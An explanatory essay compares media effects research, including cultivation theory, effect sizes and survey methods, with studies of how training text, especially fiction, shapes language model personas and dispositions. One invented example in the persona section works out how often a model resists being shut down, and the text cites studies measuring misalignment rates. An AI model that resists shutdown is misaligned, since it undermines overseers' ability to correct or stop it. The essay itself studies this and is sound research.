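# What Media Effects Research Predicts About How Stories in Training Data Shape Language Models

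## What media effects research studies and how language models acquire dispositions

Media effects research is the branch of psychology and communication science that studies how television, film, games, news and advertising change the people who use them. The field goes back to the 1920s and 1930s and grew quickly at the end of the 1950s, after television arrived. One of its central questions is whether spending years watching or reading the same kinds of story changes what people believe or how they act.

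The same question now arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on huge collections of text, including stories, some of them about machines that turn on their makers. Since 2025, researchers have varied the mix of training text and measured how the resulting models behave. By then, media researchers had spent decades proposing ways that stories might affect audiences and disagreeing about the evidence. Some of those mechanisms may have a counterpart in a model, while others seem to need a body or a childhood. Telling them apart requires some terms from both fields.

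### Media effects and how researchers look for them

*Media Effects* (Valkenburg, Peter and Walther, 2016) defines a media effect as a change within a person that results from media use. The change can be deliberate or not, brief or lasting, and can concern beliefs, attitudes, emotions or behaviour. Someone who watches crime dramas every evening may overestimate the murder rate (a belief), favour longer prison sentences (an attitude), feel nervous on the walk home (an emotion) and buy a second lock (a behaviour), or may do only one of these. Because one kind of effect can easily occur without the others, a study of hostile thoughts is poor evidence about violent acts.

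In a laboratory experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to watch a violent film or a travel documentary, then measures both groups. Because the groups differed only by chance beforehand, a difference too large for chance must come from what they watched. This design sacrifices some realism, because the exposure lasts minutes and the outcome has to be something researchers can stage in a laboratory without hurting anyone.

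In surveys, researchers ask many people about their everyday viewing and their beliefs or behavior, then calculate how strongly the answers are correlated. A correlation doesn't show which one influences the other, because people choose their media. Valkenburg and colleagues cite research that links an aggressive temperament to watching violent content, so a correlation between violent viewing and aggression could appear even if the viewing had no effect. Age, sex and upbringing can also affect both. Surveys also compare different people at one moment, whereas a media effect is a change within one person.

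In a longitudinal (or panel) study, researchers return to the same people months or years later. They typically test whether viewing at the first visit predicts aggression at the second, among people who were equally aggressive to begin with. Measuring the supposed cause before the effect considerably strengthens the case for causation, but it can't exclude a third factor, such as a neighbourhood that keeps teenagers indoors with the television and also makes them fearful. Influence may also run both ways. In the "reinforcing spiral" that the communication researcher Michael Slater proposed in 2007, media use changes people, and those changes affect what they choose to watch next.

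### Reading an effect size

Researchers usually report the strength of such a link as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. According to Valkenburg and colleagues, most meta-analyses of media effects, which statistically combine the results of many studies, find an r between 0.10 and 0.20. The correlation is 0.18 between frightening television and children's fear, and 0.15 between advertising and attitudes to a brand. For health campaigns, it is 0.15 for wearing seat belts but only 0.05 for smoking. The correlation can also vary with study design. In one meta-analysis on their list, the correlation between media violence and criminal aggression is 0.12 in panel studies and 0.06 in experiments.

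Suppose 100 heavy viewers and 100 light viewers fill out a fear-of-crime questionnaire, and all 200 are split at the median score. If viewing and fear were unrelated, 50 people in each group would score above the median. With a correlation of r = 0.10, 55 heavy viewers and 45 light viewers would. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) explains the rule, which is to start from 50 and add 100r/2 for heavy viewers or subtract it for light viewers. The rule is exact when r is computed from the two-way splits themselves. If researchers compute r from continuous scales, such as hours watched and a fear score, and then split both at the median, a better approximation is 50 plus or minus 100r/3, or about 53 heavy viewers and 47 light viewers.

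Another common way to interpret r is to square it. An r of 0.10 then "explains" 1% of the variance, the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. That sounds like almost nothing, and Funder and Ozer think it is misleading. In their example, a game pays 5 cents if a nickel lands heads and 10 cents if a dime does. The nickel correlates with the payout at 0.447 and the dime at 0.894, a ratio of one to two that matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime seem four times as important as the nickel.

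Whether 0.10 is small depends on the comparison. The correlation between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose and sneezing is about 0.11. The average published effect in social psychology is 0.21, but publication bias (the habit of publishing positive results more often than null ones) has very likely inflated that figure. Small effects can also add up. In major league baseball, batting skill correlates with the result of a single turn at bat at only 0.056, yet over some 550 turns a season it separates good players from bad ones. But Funder and Ozer warn that some effects level off or vanish with repetition, as when people get used to a stimulus, so a media researcher has to show that television's effects add up over the thousands of hours people watch.

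An average can also hide a lopsided distribution. The average of 0.18 for frightening television includes small groups of children with reactions severe enough to concern a clinician, and presumably many others who hardly react. Weak links are also hard to detect. A study needs about 400 people before the margin of error around an r of 0.10 excludes zero, and about 1,500 for an r of 0.05.

### The stages of training

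A language model predicts the next word. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) illustrates this with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. To estimate how likely "Call me Ishmael" is, early language models used counts of how often "me" follows "call" in a body of text and how often "Ishmael" follows "me". A modern model instead uses a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn any stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one.

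Pretraining sets those numbers. The training program feeds the network a passage, checks the probability it gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the next token is "Ishmael" and the network gave it a 1% chance, the penalty is 4.6. At 50%, the penalty is 0.7. After trillions of these predictions, the network is a base model, which will continue a recipe as a recipe and a ghost story as a ghost story.

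The next stage is midtraining, a shorter run on selected text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, which typically mixes more code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions into ordinary pretraining text.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly published models, describes the usual order of stages. First, supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction training on example conversations. Next, in preference tuning, developers supply pairs of answers and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well.

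These stages differ greatly in size. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and long-text training together, and 45 billion of post-training. Pretraining thus supplies about 97% of the tokens and post-training less than 1%, so the model is trained on nearly all of its stories before post-training begins. Token counts are a crude guide to influence, however, because post-training comes last and directly targets the assistant's conduct.

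### Dispositions in a system with many characters

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. This idea is simpler to apply to a person than to a base model, which writes piously when it continues a sermon and cruelly when it continues a villain's speech. It is hard to say which of these is the model's own tendency.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a toy example of an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers: A-types believe one set of statements, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type, and 36% only an O-type. Halfway through an article,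 a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the A-type average, 89% of the output consisted of A-type statements. The network had learned to infer the author type from the text and continue the article accordingly, but as a whole it held neither set of beliefs.

Researchers call such a simulated character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A persona may write formally at work and loosely among friends, but how it responds to each situation stays the same. Real models simulate a vast number of personas, and in *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the helpful chatbot is one of them. In their view, post-training refines the traits of a character they call the Assistant, who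 answers users in dialogues.

The idea has a compact mathematical form. Let x be the prompt, b a behaviour and z a persona, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(b | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(b | z, x)

The probability of a behaviour given a prompt is the sum, over all personas, of the persona's probability given the prompt times the probability that this persona shows that behaviour. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with an integral over speakers' states, including their emotions, beliefs and goals. Clues about who is speaking build up token by token, as Andreas points out, so a model need not literally pick a character and then speak as it.

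A model's disposition is the left-hand side of the formula, taken over many prompts, while a persona's disposition is the last factor, what that character tends to do. Training text can therefore change a model's behaviour by changing which persona appears or what a persona does. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, call the two factors persona selection and persona realization, and stress that the split describes what a model does without implying two separate parts inside it.

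An invented example shows why the routes matter. Suppose a model is given a prompt saying that an AI system will soon be shut down. The model continues as a careful assistant with probability 0.9 and as a film robot with probability 0.1. The assistant resists 5% of the time and the robot 50%, so the model resists in 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5% of cases. Adding robot stories to the training data could raise this total to 14% either by doubling the robot's probability to 0.2 or by leaving the probabilities unchanged and making the assistant resist 10% of the time. A test that measures only the total cannot distinguish these two cases. A prompt that clearly establishes the careful assistant as the speaker could, because the assistant would still resist 5% of the time in the first case but 10% in the second.

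Prompts in actual experiments rarely make it certain which persona the model should adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when it acts as a given persona. The paper tests for this prior by telling the model that it is an AI assistant. That description fits many fictional machines as well as a helpful chatbot, so the measure probably mixes both routes. The distinction between the routes also depends on how finely we separate personas. If an assistant that resists and an assistant that obeys count as two personas, every change in behaviour becomes a change of persona. The distinction is useful only if a persona is fairly stable, with values that hold across situations.

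Researchers disagree about how far the formula still applies after post-training. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, and that the result no longer resembles a mixture of human speakers in any simple way. *The persona selection model* formally describes a mixture that post-training narrows but does not eliminate. Each training example gives more weight to the versions of the Assistant that would have answered that way, and the prompt still affects which of the remaining versions appears. Evidence from inside the models fits this second view somewhat better. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked four traits as directions in a model's internal activity and found them within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase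 them. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure whether personas account for everything an AI assistant does.

### Where a viewer and a model differ

Surveys of viewers have trouble separating the effects of a program from the traits that led people to watch it. Language models avoid this problem because the developer chooses their training texts. Tice and colleagues could therefore compare four versions of one model that differed only in their training text about AI, while researchers cannot compare the same child raised on different television. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model trains on its own answers, so its current tendencies affect what it learns from next.

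A viewer of crime dramas can also learn about crime from their own street and from neighbours who have or haven't been burgled. A language model trained only on text has no such experience, and Andreas notes that it lacks the social and perceptual surroundings in which people learn what words are for. Stories might therefore influence it more than they influence a viewer. However, its training text also includes crime statistics and court reports, in quantities no viewer could get through, and it has to predict those as well as the thrillers.

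The largest difference between people and language models as audiences is probably that developers train a model to predict its texts. A person can enjoy a film and forget it, but every passage in training adjusts the model's parameters to make that passage more likely. Some effect is therefore certain, but how far it generalizes is an open question. Learning to predict a murderous computer's lines will make the model better at writing murderous computers. It changes the Assistant only if the model becomes more likely to produce that character when a user asks for help, or if the Assistant itself starts to behave more like that character.

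The numbers from the two fields also measure different things. In a human study, 55 against 45 is a count of people, while a misalignment rate of 45% in a model study is the share of test scenarios in which one model picked the action its developers do not want. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to train a single version, and they calculated their margins of error by rewording the questions in eight ways. Those margins show how steady one model's answers are, but not how much a second model trained on the same texts would differ.

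## Narrative text in training data and what fiction adds to a model

Stories made up a large part of the training data for early language models. OpenAI trained the first GPT, the 2018 forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on a single collection of about 7,000 books, nearly all of them fiction. Developers have since added far more text of other kinds, and researchers have only begun to measure how much of it is narrative.

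### Novels from BookCorpus to LLaMA

Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had built the collection, BookCorpus, a few years earlier to match film subtitles to sentences in books. They downloaded free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks, and reported 11,038 books. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) found only 7,185 different books, because thousands of the files were duplicates. Romance made up 26% of the collection and fantasy 14%, and a separate vampire folder held 600 books.

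BookCorpus is an unrepresentative sample of literature, and it represents human life even less well. Roland and So explain that part of its appeal was that it offered whole books with their sentences in order. In 2018, Google used it together with the English Wikipedia to train BERT, which many researchers then copied and extended.

The share of books in training data has fallen since then. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 24% for BERT, 16% for GPT-3 and 4.5% for LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023. The number of books has grown, however. The journalist Alex Reisner counted about 170,000 in LLaMA's training data, including books by Margaret Atwood and Stephen King. Roughly a third, or around 57,000, were fiction. If these were about as long as the other books, fiction made up some 1.5% of what LLaMA trained on.

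### Measuring narrative on the web

Counting novels misses the stories that people tell in forum posts, news reports and reviews. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) looks for these stories in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens, nearly all in English. It treats narrative as a matter of degree and breaks it down into 12 features.

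| Group | Feature | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Focalization | Events reach the reader through one character's perspective |
| Agency | Emotion | A character's feelings are central |
| Agency | Cognition | A character's thoughts, reasoning or wishes are central |
| Agency | Change of state | A character's body, mind, relationships or situation changes |
| Agency | Conflict | A character struggles with others, with themselves or with the world |
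| Setting | Concreteness | The language is tangible, not abstract |
| Setting | Temporal grounding | The passage fixes a time, such as a year or a season |
| Setting | Spatial grounding | The passage fixes a place, such as a city or a room |
| Setting | Sensory detail | Sights, sounds and other sensations are prominent |
| Events | Event density | Many things happen per token |
| Events | Temporal sequencing | Neighbouring events have a clear order in time |
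| Events | Causal density | Neighbouring events cause or enable one another |

The team first rated 400 three-sentence passages by hand, from 1 to 5, for agency and setting. A large language model then labelled tens of thousands more, and the researchers used those labels to train two classifiers small enough to run on about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. The resulting dataset, NarraDolma, is public. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human annotators agreed with each other at 0.75 for agency and 0.69 for setting. Classifier agreement with the humans was 0.68 across both, nearly as high as the agreement between humans.

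Reddit posts and old books from Project Gutenberg scored high on focalization and conflict and lower on temporal grounding. Wikipedia had the opposite profile, with many dates and hardly any description of what people think or feel. Within news and legal text, pages about crime and law scored high on conflict but low on focalization, as one would expect, since a court report can describe a punch without describing anyone's thoughts.

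Within a typical source, the scores varied almost as much as they did across the whole dataset (a standard deviation of 0.96, where 1 would mean just as much). Reddit, where one user relives a violent childhood and another asks for design ideas, varied more than the whole dataset (1.09), while Wikipedia varied less (0.68). Johnson and colleagues also sorted pages using labels from *Organize the Web* (2025), which introduced a tool for rebalancing training data by topic and format. This reduced the typical spread only slightly, to 0.92 within a topic and 0.89 within a format, and "Creative writing" was one of the most varied formats. A developer who wanted more inner perspective in the training data would therefore have to select individual documents, because adding more Reddit would also add a lot of other material.

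These results don't show what fraction of training text is narrative, because three quarters of the sample came from passages that an earlier classifier had marked as probably narrative, and the researchers left out code, mathematics and scientific papers. Even in this sample, scores on the five agency features clustered near 1, the bottom of the scale, so text with a perceiving, feeling character is presumably rarer still in Dolma as a whole.

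The features also describe how a passage is told and leave out what it portrays. A true account of a divorce can get the same scores as a chapter of a novel, and a story in which a robot obeys its owner can get the same scores as one in which it kills him. Most theories of media effects depend on this missing information, such as how often violence occurs and whether anyone punishes it.

### What novels added to BERT

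Roland and So tested what fiction does to a model by training two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, while the other got a quarter of its words from a fresh copy of BookCorpus. Everything else was the same. BERT fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides, whereas the models described so far predict the next word. Roland and So therefore hid words in passages that were in neither version's training data and counted how many each version filled in correctly.

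| Training text | Correct on Wikipedia | Correct on novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 66% |

Replacing a quarter of the encyclopedia text with novels lowered the score on Wikipedia by two percentage points and raised the score on fiction by twelve. The average logarithmic penalty for each hidden word fell from 2.38 to 1.66 on novels, so the model trained partly on novels typically gave the right word about twice the probability (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). On Wikipedia the penalty rose from 1.72 to 1.88, which corresponds to a probability about 15% lower.

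Training on fiction improved a model's predictions for a couple of dozen words in Wikipedia articles. This is more informative than its improvement on novels, which is to be expected. Many of the words were pronouns (*you*, *she*, *him*, *them*). Others were modal verbs such as *could* and *would*, words for thinking and wanting (*know*, *want*), and words that go with conversation (*say*, *asks*). A few, such as the euro and pound signs, have no obvious connection to stories.

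Results for proper names got worse, and *Michelle* and *Ronnie* were among the five words with the largest declines. Roland and So point out that a name seems to refer to somebody outside the text, whereas a pronoun refers to somebody the text has already introduced. To choose between *him* and *her*, a model has to keep track of who is in the scene. The modal verbs are linked to speech, since *wouldn't* and *couldn't* occurred only inside quotation marks in the test articles.

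The two models also generated different kinds of sentences. BERT can generate text by repeatedly refilling hidden words in a sentence until a new sentence emerges. The Wikipedia model produced lines about elections, nesting birds, chart positions and hockey dates. About half the sentences from the other model contained dialogue, and another quarter described someone's thoughts or actions. One of its sentences reads, "because i blame you," i promised, "for dating people and killing the culprits."

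Finally, Roland and So looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped the most, taking one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. In an example from a romance, a woman in a hospital bed sees her lover clench his jaw and concludes that he wants to argue. She infers an intention from a physical sign, and the model with novels in its training data was better at predicting the words that express this inference.

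Roland and So conclude that fiction gives a model what the literary theorist James Phelan calls a "somebody", a character who wants things and acts to get them. This fits the description of a model as a mixture of personas. Nearly all of Wikipedia uses the same impersonal voice, while 7,000 novels contain thousands of speakers with motives, and a model that has to predict their lines needs some way to represent those speakers.

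However, the experiment cannot show that the *fictional* part matters, because its only comparison is with an encyclopedia. Almost any text in which people talk to each other would have supplied more pronouns and dialogue. A third model trained on 500 million words of Reddit or letters would have helped to separate the two explanations. Johnson and colleagues found high focalization scores on Reddit, which makes the alternative quite plausible. BERT is also a small model from 2018, and there was only one training run for each version.

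The line about killing the culprits shows that the model can write a murderous lover, but Roland and So did not measure the model's dispositions. They did not test what either version would choose when something was at stake, and a model of this kind has no Assistant persona whose conduct could change.

### Does fiction teach a model how people behave?

*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that novels explain people by tracing how a character's inner state leads to an action and then to its social consequences. It adds that novels show several people misunderstanding each other at once, which biographies seldom do. If so, novels would be unusually good training data for predicting human behaviour. They would also be a likely source of wrong ideas about it, since characters such as the jealous husbands in thrillers may not behave like real people.

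No experiment supports this argument directly, and the closest test results are mixed. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) reports how a trained model scored after it was made to unlearn one source of its training text at a time. After unlearning books, the model scored 47% on a test of general common sense, compared with 57% to 65% after unlearning other sources, such as web pages or economics texts. But on a test about people's motives and reactions it scored 43%, in the middle of the range for the other sources. If novels were the main source of social understanding, the score on the second test should have fallen more than the score on the first.

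Longpre and colleagues tested this more directly by training models from scratch with one source missing. The models' common-sense scores, which combine social and physical questions, fell by 6.5 without books and by 5.9 without biomedical papers. Biomedical papers are unlikely to teach a model much about daily life, so much of the drop may come from having less text or less varied text. "Books" in both studies also includes more than novels, so the results are weak evidence for or against an effect of fiction.

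### Comparisons that come closer to conduct

The clearest separation of fiction from non-fiction comes from Norway, where the government wanted to know what authors' work was worth to AI developers. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and then continued training it separately on different collections. Non-fiction books raised the total score on 28 language tasks by 3.2%, and newspapers raised it by 6.4%. A collection of translated books lowered it by 1.1%. The 117,000 fiction books lowered it by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied.

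Most of these tasks measure skills such as translation or summarizing. One group is closer to the concerns of media research because it tests for social bias and belief in common misconceptions. Training on fiction lowered the score on this group from 53.5 to 48.0, while training on non-fiction raised it to 56.5. Newspapers lowered it to 48.0 too, so the drop can't be attributed to the stories being made up. The fiction collection was also less than half the size of the non-fiction one, and the training runs were equally long, so the model went through the fiction more times. De la Rosa and colleagues later trained four of their models to follow instructions, but not the one with extra fiction, so its behavior as an assistant is unknown.

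Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output. They gave each model the beginning of a text, had it generate 25 continuations, and used an automatic classifier to check these for insults, obscenity and threats. Books contained more of this language than the other sources in their data. When they left books out of the training data, the overall score for toxic output fell by 6.2%.

That figure averages three tests, and most of it comes from one of them. With harmless openings, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation barely changed, from 45.4% to 43.5%. With already toxic openings, it fell from 88.9% to 87.4%. The large relative change was on prompts about gender, race and religion, where the rate of toxic answers fell from 4.6% to 4.0%, with margins of error of 0.7 and 0.8 points. Removing a collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended lowered the overall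 score by 5.2%, nearly as much as removing the books. Removing the books may have had a small effect, but it looks like the effect of removing coarse language from any source. A base model that continues a text rudely may also just be writing a rude character well.

None of these comparisons measured a disposition. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026), a survey of research on language models and narrative, still lists the narrative impact of pretraining as a subject for future work. A proper test would be to pretrain two models, one with novels and one with an equal amount of true stories and conversation, give both the same post-training, and compare how the two assistants act. The experiments that do measure conduct vary only stories about particular kinds of character.

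## Cultivation: repeated portrayals and beliefs about the world

Cultivation theory is about how the events in stories affect audiences, depending on what happens, how often, and to whom. George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, developed it starting in the late 1960s. Its central claim is that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe the real world resembles the one on the screen.

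### Television as one system of stories

Gerbner was interested in television as a whole. While cultivation theory was taking shape, three networks attracted more than 90% of the American evening audience, and each competed for as much of it as possible. *Growing Up with Television* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 2002) argues that this commercial pressure makes programs alike under the surface. Westerns and hospital dramas, for example, tend to show the same sorts of people winning and the same sorts getting hurt. The chapter compares television to religion, which also repeats its stories to everyone, including elites. If programs are this similar, the number of hours people watch should matter more than which programs they choose.

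Gerbner thought ordinary experiments were a poor way to test such an idea. *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) points out that nearly everyone lives with television, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Television may also keep beliefs as they are, which an experimenter looking for change would record as no effect. These are fair points, but they leave the theory heavily dependent on surveys.

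*Cultivation Theory* (Callanan and Rosenberger, 2017) describes the three parts of Gerbner's research project, Cultural Indicators. Institutional process analysis examines the policies that control the flow of media messages. Message system analysis counts what appears on the screen. Cultivation analysis, which has attracted most of the research, compares those counts with what viewers believe.

For the counts, coders watched samples of network drama that totaled 1,674 programs by 1979. They recorded only plain physical violence, in which somebody hurts or kills a person or credibly threatens to. It occurred in 80% of the programs, and 64% of leading characters committed or suffered it. In prime time, six older women were victims for every one who was violent, while older men hurt others slightly more often than others hurt them. Gerbner took this unevenness in risk to be the main lesson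 of television violence, because it shows viewers who has power.

The researchers then write survey questions with a "television answer", which fits the world on the screen, and an alternative that fits official statistics. They divide respondents into light, medium and heavy viewers. The "cultivation differential" is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. The researchers calculate it separately for groups such as people with and without a college education, to avoid mistaking a difference in schooling for an effect of television.

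### One question worked through

In March 1979, interviewers asked a national sample of American adults whether about one or about ten people out of 100 are involved in some kind of violence in any given week. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 30% of all characters and 64% of major characters were involved in violence, so "about ten" is the television answer. Gerbner and colleagues cite a real-world figure of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people and mention other estimates of up to 3.3.

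Those crime rates are annual, but the question is about a week. Even the highest is only 0.06 per 100 people per week, so "one in 100" is itself about 16 times too high if violence means violent crime. Respondents may have been thinking of something broader, including unreported fights and slaps, in which case the right answer is hard to determine. The question can therefore be used to test whether heavy viewers lean towards the higher number, but not whether light viewers are correct.

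Heavy viewers chose "ten" more often overall, but the difference depended on income. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers chose it. Among light viewers with higher incomes, 62% did, while heavy viewers with middle or high incomes chose it about as often as people with low incomes. So most light viewers also gave the television answer, and heavy viewing went with a further increase only in the income groups where fewer light viewers gave it.

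The report discusses these answers as if people had estimated their own chances of encountering violence, although the printed question is about the whole country. Someone can easily believe that violence is common but happens to other people.

### From estimates to attitudes

Researchers call an effect on people's estimates of how common something is a first-order effect. In another example, television drama of the period showed few people over 65, and heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to think that there were fewer old people than 20 years earlier, although the number was growing quickly.

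But some distortions on television don't carry over into viewers' beliefs. In the 1970s and 1980s, men outnumbered women on television by three to one, yet *Growing Up with Television* notes that heavy viewers do not underestimate how many women there are. Everybody meets women every day, but few people regularly witness a violent crime. First-order effects probably depend on viewers having little experience of their own to compare with what they see on television. Heavy viewers did score higher on a scale of sexist attitudes, which suggests that television can influence what people think about a group without affecting how large they think it is.

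Attitudes of this kind are second-order effects. The best-known example is the "mean world" finding. Gerbner and colleagues combined three questions into an index of mistrust: whether most people would take advantage of you if they got the chance, whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people, and whether people are mostly just looking out for themselves. In American surveys from 1975 and 1978, hours of viewing correlated with this index at 0.12.

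No statistic records what share of people deserve trust, so a mistrustful answer can't be called wrong the way an estimate can. Mistrust is also less directly linked to television content. Coders count shootings rather than selfishness, so the theory depends on the assumption that viewers infer selfishness from the shootings. In 1982, the communication researchers Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree proposed that viewers first learn facts from television and then build a wider outlook from them. According to *Growing Up with Television*, no evidence has supported this two-step model.

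### Mainstreaming and resonance

By 1980, researchers knew that the correlations varied a good deal between groups, and Gerbner's team added two ideas to explain why. One of these, mainstreaming, is that heavy viewing brings the outlooks of different groups closer together. The table shows the share of people who gave at least two mistrustful answers on the mean world index in surveys from 1980, 1983 and 1986.

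| Education | Light viewers | Heavy viewers |
|---|---|---|
| No college | 53% | 53% |
| Some college | 28% | 43% |

Education makes a difference of 25 percentage points among light viewers but only 10 among heavy viewers. Convergence can also mean that heavier viewing is associated with less mistrust. In the surveys from the 1970s, non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents on average, but non-white respondents who watched more television were slightly less mistrustful than those who watched less (r = -0.10). Political labels show a similar pattern. Between 1994 and 1998, 70% of Republicans who watched little television called themselves conservative, compared with 50% of those who watched a lot. Among Democrats, 48% of light viewers and 36% of heavy viewers called themselves liberal.

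Resonance means that television has more influence when it matches a person's own circumstances. For example, someone who lives on a dangerous street sees danger both there and on television. The 1979 survey combined five questions about violence and fear into an index, including the one about how many people in 100 are involved in violence. Among city dwellers with low incomes, the correlation between viewing and this index was 0.13 after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Among city dwellers with high incomes, who presumably lived in safer areas, it was zero. Beliefs about the elderly are another example. Heavy viewers over 55 were 13 percentage points more likely than light viewers of that age to believe, wrongly, that the elderly are the most frequent victims of violent crime. Among people under 30, heavy viewers were 3 points less likely than light viewers to believe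 this.

Mainstreaming and resonance are each plausible, but together they can explain almost any result. When poorer people showed no effect on the single question about violence, Gerbner and colleagues cited mainstreaming. When poorer city dwellers showed the strongest effect on an index containing that same question, they cited resonance. They also write that positive and negative correlations can both count as evidence of cultivation, depending on where a group starts. Some of their figures fit neither idea very well. Outside the cities, the adjusted correlation was about as high for people with high incomes (0.12) as for those with low incomes (0.10). For a convincing test, researchers would need to state in advance which groups should converge and which should show a stronger effect.

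### Why examples from fiction might count as evidence

Adults know that police dramas are invented, but these shows may still affect their estimates of real crime. Michael Shapiro and Annie Lang suggested in 1991 that this could happen because people forget that a remembered event came from television. Marie-Louise Mares tested this idea in 1996 and found that people who tended to confuse fiction with reality saw the world as meaner and more violent.

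The psychologist L. J. Shrum proposed that television can influence people's beliefs even when they don't confuse fiction with reality, because they usually don't consider where their examples come from. Suppose an interviewer asks what share of murders involve strangers. Hardly anyone knows, so most people judge by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who watches crime drama every evening can easily recall recent, vivid examples, so their estimate goes up. If asked, they could say that all of those murders were on television.

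*Growing Up with Television* describes some of Shrum's evidence. Heavy viewers answered questions about the social world faster than light viewers, and in the direction that cultivation theory predicts. This would be expected if relevant examples come to mind more easily for them, but people also answer quickly when they have held an opinion for years, wherever they got it. Better evidence comes from Shrum's finding that the effect of viewing on people's answers shrinks when they think carefully or when something reminds them where their examples come from. A reminder gives people no new information about crime, so if it lowers their estimates, they must have been using examples that they would reject on reflection.

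This account works best for first-order effects, where people estimate a number on the spot. It is less clear that people decide whether to trust their neighbours by recalling examples of betrayal. The account also makes the effect look rather shallow, since an estimate that a simple reminder can correct isn't really a settled belief about the world.

### The size of the effect

*Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) reports that Michael Morgan and James Shanahan's meta-analysis from the 1990s found an average correlation of 0.091. A much larger meta-analysis has since found 0.107, based on 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples going back to the 1970s.

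*Growing Up with Television* gives two reasons to take such a small correlation seriously. The first is that light viewers may still watch several hours a day and live among people who watch more, so comparing them with heavy viewers misses any effect television has on everyone. This is reasonable, but no comparison between viewers can test it. The second is that a difference of a few percentage points across a whole population can decide an election. This argument is correct only if television causes the difference.

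The larger meta-analysis found bigger effects in smaller samples. This is a typical sign of publication bias, because an effect in a small study has to be large to reach statistical significance. The true average may therefore be below 0.107. Morgan and Shanahan, who co-wrote *Growing Up with Television*, worked on both meta-analyses.

The average correlation has stayed about the same over five decades, even though television went from three networks to hundreds of channels and then streaming. Supporters think this is because the underlying stories haven't changed much. Callanan and Rosenberger note that ownership has become more concentrated, with 50 companies producing 90% of American media in 1983 and only six by 2011. But the stability could also be evidence against the theory. If cultivation depends on everyone watching the same stories, it should have weakened as audiences split up.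 A correlation that survives such a change may come from lasting differences between heavy and light viewers.

Total viewing had a stronger effect than viewing of particular genres, as Gerbner would have expected, but the effect of total viewing has weakened over time. In single studies of fear of crime, particular genres often have the stronger effect. Holbert, Shah and Kwak (2004), in *Fear, Authority, and Justice*, used large national surveys from 1999 and 2000 to compare three types of program. People who watched more news and police reality shows were more afraid of crime, while people who watched more crime drama were not. If that result generalizes, viewers distinguish to some extent between real and invented crime, and fiction contributes less to their fear.

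Social media differs from television in that no two users see the same feed. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, combined 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an average of 0.123. Effects were larger for specific types of content than for general use, the reverse of the pattern for television. This would make sense if effects depend on the material a person repeatedly sees, since an hour of social media could contain almost anything. A study of Australian students fits this explanation too. Those who watched more American programs, especially crime and adventure, were more likely to see Australia as mean and dangerous, while watching Australian programs had no such link. Surprisingly, students who watched more American programs were no more likely to see the United States that way.

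### Neighbourhoods, incomes and other rival explanations

The most direct challenge came in 1979, when Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto neighbourhoods with different crime rates. Heavy viewers were more afraid, but the relationship disappeared once Doob and Macdonald accounted for local crime. People in dangerous areas had good reason to be afraid, and they also watched more television.

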